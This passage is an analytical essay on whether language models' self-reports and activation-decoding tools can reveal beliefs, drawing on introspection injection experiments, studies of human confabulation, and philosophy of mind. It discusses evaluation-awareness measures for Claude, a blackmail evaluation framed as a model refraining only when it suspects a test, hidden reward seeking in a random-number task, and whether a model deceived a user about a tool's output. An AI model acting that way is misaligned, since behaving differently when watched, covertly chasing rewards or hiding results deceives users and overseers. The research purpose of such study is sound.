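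Developers have a practical reason to move in this direction. *MUX* estimates that written reasoning uses 2.4 to 5.9 times as many tokens as continuous methods do. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had used a related design, the looped Transformer, in Astra. A looped model passes its activations through the same layers several times, so it can do more sequential computation before it has to write anything. The safety experts Fortune quoted were less worried about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further, until nobody could read the steps at all.

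### How people explain themselves

People's accounts of their own reasoning have similar faults. In a 1977 paper, Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often have no direct access to the processes behind their judgements and explain those judgements using general beliefs about what causes them. In one study, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. About 40% chose the pair on the far right and 12% the pair on the far left, but nobody gave position as the reason. Claude's account of carrying the one looks like the same sort of mistake, because it describes a common way to add instead of the way Claude used.

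Šekrst and Geld review the later evidence, including the choice-blindness experiments of Johansson and colleagues (2005). People chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenters sometimes secretly swapped the photographs before asking them why. Many participants didn't notice and explained why they preferred the face they had rejected. A later analysis found few systematic differences in language between these explanations and genuine ones, so a reader couldn't have told them apart by their fluency. The experimenters could identify the false ones only because they had a separate record of the choice. Saved activations can serve as such a record for a model, if someone can interpret them.

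People don't make up everything they report about their decisions. Smith and Miller objected in 1978 that Nisbett and Wilson compared individual reports with effects measured across groups. If an item's position sways a quarter of shoppers, most of those who don't mention it are right not to. Bürger and colleagues account for this by requiring the texts to mention an influence only as often as it must have had an effect. Rebouillat and colleagues (2021) found that people's reports in a choice-blindness experiment drew on both internal evidence about the decision and the misleading feedback, and relied more on the feedback when the internal evidence was weak.

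Ericsson and Simon distinguished two kinds of report that correspond fairly well to the two roles of a chain of thought. People can say aloud what they are attending to while they work, or they can explain why they did something, which requires further inference. A meta-analysis of 94 studies by Fox and colleagues (2011) found that thinking aloud had no detectable average effect on accuracy, while having to describe or explain one's thinking was associated with changes in performance. So asking for an explanation can alter the process being explained.

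*Verbal overshadowing* is the best-known example. In 1990, Schooler and Engstler-Schooler reported that describing a robber's face after watching a film of the robbery made people worse at picking him out of a set of photographs. Dozens of laboratories repeated the experiment for a joint report in 2014 and confirmed the effect, though its size depended a lot on timing. Correct identifications fell by about 4 percentage points when people wrote the description straight after the film, and by about 16 points when they wrote it 20 minutes later, just before seeing the photographs.

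Models can also lose accuracy this way. In Lanham and colleagues' tests, reasoning lowered an assistant's score on a text-completion task from 71% to 66%. The resemblance may be superficial, since nobody has shown that the causes are alike. Describing an activation after the fact doesn't carry this risk, because a bad description doesn't change the saved numbers.

### Asking about an injected state

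A model's statements about itself might only imitate what people write about themselves. Jack Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this by putting a known state into the model. He obtained a vector for a concept by comparing activations on, for example, a text in capital letters and the same text in ordinary type. He told Claude that a researcher might inject a thought, added the vector to its activations in some trials, and asked whether it noticed anything. When he injected the vector for capital letters, Claude reported something related to loudness or shouting.

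At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. Claude had to report the injection before it mentioned the concept, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own text. This is good evidence that a model's report can sometimes depend on the internal state it describes.

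A report that is right only 20% of the time when there is something to report is much more informative if it is positive. Suppose that half of all trials contain an injection. After a "no", the chance that there was one is still

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 1} \approx 44\%$$

so the denial has barely changed the odds. Lindsey also warns that the further details Claude gave, such as how the injected thought felt, may be made up even when it named the right concept.

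Another of his experiments resembles choice blindness. He put an unrelated word such as "bread" into Claude's reply and asked whether Claude had meant to write it. Claude usually called it an accident. But if he also injected the vector for "bread" into the activations from before the word, Claude more often accepted the word as intended and sometimes invented a reason for it. Claude's judgement about its intention therefore seems to have drawn partly on its earlier activations, which the experimenter could change to mislead it.

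*Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) repeated the detection experiment on the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and also got a success rate of 20%. Performance collapsed when the researchers asked the model to pick the concept from a list or reworded the question about whether there was an injection. The model could still classify the strength of an injection into four levels with up to 70% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. It may have been responding to how badly the injection disturbed its processing, which would not require access to what the injected vector represented.

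## Describing internal states as beliefs, plans and suspicions

"The activation carries information about tests" is a weaker claim than "the model believes it is being tested". The second claim attributes to the model both a proposition, *I am being tested*, and an attitude towards it, belief. Philosophers call belief, desire, fear and intention *propositional attitudes*. Any of them can be directed at the same proposition, and a model could also process that proposition without any such attitude, for example while writing a story about a robot that is being tested. If nothing in the network distinguishes these cases, "believes" describes the state as having structure it lacks, even if the rest of the sentence is accurate.

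### A log of attitudes

David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that researchers should aim for descriptions of this kind. His central challenge is *thought logging*, which means building a tool that records all of a system's relevant attitudes over time. Each entry would need at least an attitude, a proposition and, for some attitudes, a strength, such as

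$$(\text{belief},\ \text{"the user is a doctor"},\ 0.9)$$

Chalmers compares probes, sparse autoencoders, chain of thought and philosophical theories of content as ways to produce such a log, and finds weaknesses in all of them. One difficulty is getting from concepts to propositions. Active features for "Alice", "Bob" and "lending" don't show who lent something to whom. A probe can target a whole proposition, but only one that somebody has already thought of.

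Identifying a system's attitude toward a proposition is even harder than identifying the proposition. A probe that separates true statements from false ones might track what the model accepts, what most people say, or what the user would like to hear. A log of a system's attitudes also can't be complete, because anyone who believes that 7 is less than 8 presumably also believes that 7 is less than 9, 10, and so on. Someone therefore has to decide which attitudes are relevant. Keeping such a log also assumes that the system has attitudes.

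### Whether there are beliefs to find

Churchland's *eliminativism* holds that even people don't have beliefs. He thought everyday psychology was a theory that had hardly improved in over two thousand years and fitted badly with neuroscience. Chemists stopped using the word "phlogiston" rather than discovering what it really was, and Churchland expected "belief" to be abandoned in the same way.

In 1990, Ramsey, Stich and Garon pointed out that describing a system as having beliefs implies that each belief can cause behaviour separately, which might not be true of the system. For example, someone may believe that both her keys and her post are at her office, but go there only because of her belief about the keys. Their paper described a small neural network that stored sixteen propositions in the same set of weights, with no separate part for each. If human memory works like that, they argued,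 people have no beliefs in the ordinary sense.

Daniel Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) sets an easier standard. He printed a pattern of black and white bars as 900 dots, then flipped some of the dots at random. Anyone can describe the result by listing every dot, which takes 900 bits. The alternative is to describe the bars and then correct the errors, which takes a few bits for the bars and about

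$$900 \times H(\varepsilon), \qquad H(\varepsilon) = -\varepsilon\log_2\varepsilon - (1-\varepsilon)\log_2(1-\varepsilon)$$

for the errors, where $\varepsilon$ is the share of flipped dots. With 1% flipped, the corrections take about 73 bits, and with 25%, about 730. With 50% flipped, they take all 900, and the pattern has gone. For Dennett, a pattern is real if describing it saves something in this way. Beliefs are real if attributing them predicts behaviour much more briefly than a full physical description would, even with some errors. They don't have to be separate parts of the brain.

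On Dennett's view, "the model believes it is being tested" can be true even if no single direction in activation space represents that belief. But he accepts that two people may see different patterns in the same behaviour, each with its own errors, and that there may be no further fact about which is right.

W. V. Quine had argued for a similar conclusion about translation. If speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past, the word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and a translator can make either fit by adjusting the rest of the translation. Donald Davidson extended the problem to beliefs and desires, which an interpreter has to work out together. Suppose that a model refrains from blackmail whenever

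$$p \times L > G$$

where $p$ is how likely it thinks a test is, $L$ is how much it minds failing one, and $G$ is what it would gain by blackmail. A model with $p = 0.1$ and $L = 10$ makes the same choices as one with $p = 0.5$ and $L = 2$. A model that never suspects a test but strongly objects to blackmail could also behave the same way, and an auditor would want to know which of these it was.

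Davidson thought much of this freedom was harmless, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. The freedom in the blackmail example isn't harmless, because the models would act differently if someone changed their estimate of the chance of a test. If they became certain the situation was real, the first two would resort to blackmail for any gain, while the third would still refrain. If the first two became certain it was a test, the first would refrain for gains below 10 and the second for gains below 2. Further evidence can therefore distinguish the models. Quine's indeterminacy is supposed to remain after all such evidence is in, so saved activations wouldn't remove it, but an auditor can accept two descriptions that never lead to different predictions.

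### Belief and tacit knowledge in language models

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, the philosophers Goldstein and Levinstein ask what existing theories of belief imply for language models. On *interpretationism*, which they associate with Dennett and Davidson, a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it best explains its behaviour, whatever is inside it. On *representationalism*, a belief is an internal state that represents a proposition and plays the right part in producing behaviour. They think there is strong evidence that language models have internal representations, but find the evidence for belief inconclusive on both theories.

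The most serious threat they see is that a small change in the prompt can make a model act quite differently, which makes it hard to treat its outputs as steps towards a settled goal. They suggest two replies. Each conversation might create a separate agent, so that one wants to win at chess and another wants to write a poem. Or one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, might produce all the different outputs, in which case the model sometimes says things it doesn't believe. If a model gives inconsistent answers, the first reply implies that two agents disagree, while the second implies that a single agent may be lying.

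Coding agents strengthen the case for attributing beliefs, because they can pursue a goal through many steps and revise a plan that fails. But Goldstein and Levinstein point out that users set these goals, that an agent often starts each session with no memory of earlier ones, and that its apparent aims may be a patchwork produced by training and instructions.

Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, defends a more modest description, using the philosopher Martin Davies's 1990 account of *tacit knowledge*. A network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs may behave as if it followed the rule "pointy ears mean cat", and equally as if it followed "slitted pupils mean cat". Conforming to a rule is therefore easy, and tacit knowledge also requires a cause inside the network that corresponds to the rule, although the network needn't contain the rule as a sentence.

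A network that answers "Paris" to many differently worded questions about where the Eiffel Tower is might have memorised each answer separately, or it might produce them all with a single mechanism. Changing that mechanism would change every answer, while changing one memorised answer would leave the others alone. Budding uses this difference to reply to Quine, who asked how anyone could tell which rule guides a speaker when several fit the speaker's behaviour.

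Davies doubted that neural networks could meet his conditions. They require inputs with similar meanings to share a property that sends them to the same mechanism, but a network represents "coffee" slightly differently in every context. Budding answers that it is enough for similar inputs to have nearby vectors. As evidence, she cites experiments by Meng and colleagues, who edited a model's stored fact about a landmark's location and found that its answers to reworded questions changed too.

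This reply works against memorisation as an explanation, but not against every alternative. A single mechanism could represent either "the Eiffel Tower is in Paris" or "texts about the Eiffel Tower mention Paris", and changing it might alter the same answers in either case. Budding also leaves open whether tacit knowledge counts as knowledge, since a system may have it without the concepts needed to state it and may use it only in narrow circumstances.

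### Measuring suspicion

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues needed to decide when an NLA's text was evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected a test. They took transcripts from 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of capabilities. From each transcript, they picked 50 random tokens of Claude's response and generated a description of the activation at each. A language model then judged whether each description referred to a test or benchmark. They counted a transcript as "aware" if at least one description did. A separate judge checked whether Claude had mentioned a test in its own words.

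For comparison, when the same procedure was applied to 50 transcripts of Anthropic staff using Claude to write code, two (4%) counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The measure exceeded 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and Claude never mentioned a test on seven of those 10.

Counting a transcript on the strength of one description in 50 makes the measure sensitive to rare errors. If the judge wrongly flags a share $q$ of descriptions, and its errors are independent, it flags

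$$1 - (1-q)^{50}$$

of the transcripts. An error rate of one in a thousand would be enough to reach 5%. Two of the researchers checked 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the judge on 97%, but that sample is too small to establish an error rate so low. The coding transcripts are a better check, though with only 50 of them, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. An evaluation that scored just above 5% is therefore weak evidence of anything.

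The researchers also changed conditions that should affect how strongly Claude suspects a test:

- **Evaluation or real use.** The measure was generally higher on evaluations than on real traffic.
- **Steering.** They took the difference between activations on a prompt that mentioned testing and on a matched prompt that didn't, and added it to every layer. On all six evaluations they tried, this raised the measure, and subtracting the difference lowered it.
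- **Realism.** Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more natural. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. The measure fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several of the differences were within the noise.

The measure moved as predicted each time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using it only to compare conditions, and don't claim that a score of 20% means Claude thinks a test is 20% likely. On the blackmail evaluation, the score was lower than the rate at which Claude openly mentioned a test, and even descriptions of tokens next to such a mention didn't include the suspicion.

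### A belief or a look

Šekrst and Geld object that the three manipulations show only that some state tracks the difference between evaluations and real use. That state wouldn't have to be a belief about being tested, because a state that encoded how artificial a prompt looks, or whether it is formatted like a benchmark, would have changed in the same way.

Some of the descriptions that counted as aware support this objection. One mentioned a "GPQA-style question" (GPQA is a set of difficult science questions), and another mentioned the task format of SWE-bench, a coding benchmark. A model could recognise these formats without believing that it is being tested, as a student does when practising on old exam papers. Similarly, in the two coding transcripts, the model could be representing evaluations because the user is talking about them.

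Steering left the prompt unchanged, so the result seems harder to explain by the prompt's appearance. But if the verbalizer was given the steered activations, its input already contained the added vector, and it could have described that vector whether or not Claude had come to suspect anything.

A better test would separate what a prompt looks like from what the model has reason to think about it. Researchers could train two copies of a model on documents about two invented companies, Harrow and Calder. One copy would learn that requests from Harrow always come from testers and those from Calder always come from customers, while the other would learn the reverse. Both would then receive the same prompts, some artificial and some realistic, each naming one of the companies but not mentioning testing. The original model's verbalizer, which had never seen the documents, would describe the copies'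 activations.

| Look of the prompt | What the copy has learned about the company | Measure, if the state tracks the look | Measure, if the state tracks being tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | Tester | High | High |
| Artificial | Customer | High | Low |
| Realistic | Tester | Low | High |
| Realistic | Customer | Low | Low |

Any consistent difference between the copies on the same prompt would have to come from what they had learned, as with the models that had different secret words. If the measure rose both for artificial prompts and for testers, the state would partly track each of them.

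A high score in the "tester" rows still wouldn't establish belief, because the model might just associate the company's name with the word "tester". A belief should combine with other information to guide action. The researchers could tell the model in some runs that testers reward caution and in others that they reward speed. If the model believes it is being tested, it should become more cautious when told that testers reward caution and faster when told that they reward speed. It isn't obvious why an association with testers alone would push behaviour in opposite directions. The researchers could then remove the state from the activations and see whether both effects disappear.

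Experimenters using this design know what the model has learned, so they needn't observe its beliefs directly. Šekrst and Geld argue that the usual advice, to treat NLA texts as hypotheses and check them by other means, fails for suspicion and hidden goals because production models have no ground truth to check against. Planting the belief provides one, but only for the altered copies. A suspicion that a model learns in ordinary training might take a different form.

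### From "reward" to "penalty"

In another experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while a line of code in the system prompt rewarded even ones. The model almost always answered with an even number and never mentioned the reward. Without the system prompt, it always gave an odd number.

In the NLA's description of the reward code's closing bracket, even numbers were rewarded. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" and steered Claude at that bracket with the difference between the two reconstructions, as they had with the rabbit. Claude gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector of the same kind, and it still always answered with a number. There was no odd number in the edited text, so the result is hard to explain as a simple push towards a particular word, as "mouse" might have been in the couplet. The researchers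 take it as evidence that the description captured a belief Claude held before it chose a number.

Šekrst and Geld prefer a weaker reading. The added vector carries the content of the edit, so Claude may have reacted as it would to a prompt saying that even numbers are penalised. The state clearly affects the choice, but it could be a belief, a representation of the instructions, or a tendency towards certain outputs.

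Two more edits could narrow this down. If the state has the structure of a proposition, what matters is how "even" or "odd" combines with "rewarded" or "penalised":

| Edited description | Number Claude should give if the whole proposition matters |
|---|---|
| Even is rewarded | Even |
| Even is penalised | Odd |
| Odd is rewarded | Odd |
| Odd is penalised | Even |

The last row is the most informative. A vector that promoted whatever the text mentioned would make odd numbers more likely, while one that conveyed the proposition would make even numbers more likely. Passing this test would show that the state has propositional content, but not which attitude the model has toward that content, because a model can follow an instruction without believing anything about rewards.

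The behaviour itself is also fragile. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that small changes to the prompt, or to the numerical details of the computation, affect whether Claude answers with an even number. The experiment also doesn't appear to replicate on the publicly available version of Claude. Changing the size of the reward greatly changed the rate of even answers, and a larger reward made them more common, as one would expect of a model that wanted the reward. But if the preference vanishes under changes unrelated to rewards, Goldstein and Levinstein's worry about instability applies, and "Claude believes that even numbers are rewarded" predicts little beyond the original set-up.

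### Deceiving or noticing

When the rigged tool returned 492 and Claude reported the correct 491, some of the NLA's texts mentioned deception. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded from the timing of these texts that Claude was registering the mismatch between the two numbers. The references to deception and error appeared only at the token where Claude gave its answer, and a plan to deceive should have appeared earlier. An auditor who overlooked the timing could easily conclude that Claude had planned to mislead the user about the tool's output.

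This reading is plausible, and it fits the separate evidence that Claude had worked out 491 before it called the tool. But the timing is weaker evidence than it seems. In the blackmail evaluation, the descriptions often omitted a suspicion that Claude had just put into words, so they could also have omitted a plan. The system prompt is another complication, because it told Claude that the user couldn't see the tool's output and that it should report results accurately, which already made deception a natural topic for the text.

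"Deceiving" and "noticing a discrepancy" mean mostly the same thing here, since both require the model to represent that the number it reported differs from the tool's, but they differ in what the model would do next. If the user asks what the tool returned, a model that meant to hide the result should keep hiding it, while one that merely favoured its own calculation should be willing to give the tool's answer, 492. Asking that question in many runs would be a better guide to the motive than the word "deception" in a description.

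### Familiar words for unfamiliar processing

Motive words are persuasive because people use them successfully with one another. When readers see that a model "suspects" a trap, they draw on human cases and may imagine unease, a wish to avoid being caught, and a suspicion that lasts until something removes it. None of this follows from an activation at one token. A verbalizer may also produce "suspects" because its warm start favoured the word.

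Beckmann and Queloz think language models have a kind of understanding, but one radically different from people's, partly because several mechanisms can work on the same problem in parallel. They recommend studying how these "strange minds" work and developing concepts to fit them. Šekrst and Geld worry more about how the public will interpret everyday psychological words. Anthropic announced NLAs as a way to turn Claude's thoughts into text, and news reports then said the method revealed models' actual thoughts. A regulator who accepts that claim might treat a description as testimony, or treat the absence of an incriminating description as proof of innocence.

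The best defence of describing models in terms of motives is that it often helps us predict what they will do. Nobody can follow every number in a large model, but describing a coding agent as "trying to make the tests pass" may let us predict its next ten steps quite well. Dennett would say that this predictive success is the only justification for attributing beliefs to people or machines.

But predictive success counts in favour of "believes" only if a simpler description would have done worse. Suppose that over 20 new cases, "it believes it is being tested" gives a probability of 0.9 to what the model actually does each time, while "the prompt looks artificial" gives 0.6. The advantage of the belief description is

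$$20 \times \log_2\frac{0.9}{0.6} \approx 11.7 \text{ bits}$$

If both descriptions gave 0.9, calling the state a belief would not improve the prediction, and it would encourage readers to draw untested conclusions about the model.

When Claude answered an English prompt in Russian, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described the model as fixated on the idea that the user was really a Russian speaker. But the early and persistent mentions of Russian were the main clue to the faulty training data, and the word "fixated" only added a psychological explanation.

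Researchers studied a fault in which Opus 4.6 kept writing a wrong answer, such as 48, although its working kept giving 24. The model appeared more and more frustrated. The researchers had suspected that it had memorised mathematics problems with incorrect answers. Describing the model as frustrated may help predict the tone of its next sentence, but the memorisation hypothesis predicts which wrong number will appear and implies that changing the numbers in the problem should make the fault go away.
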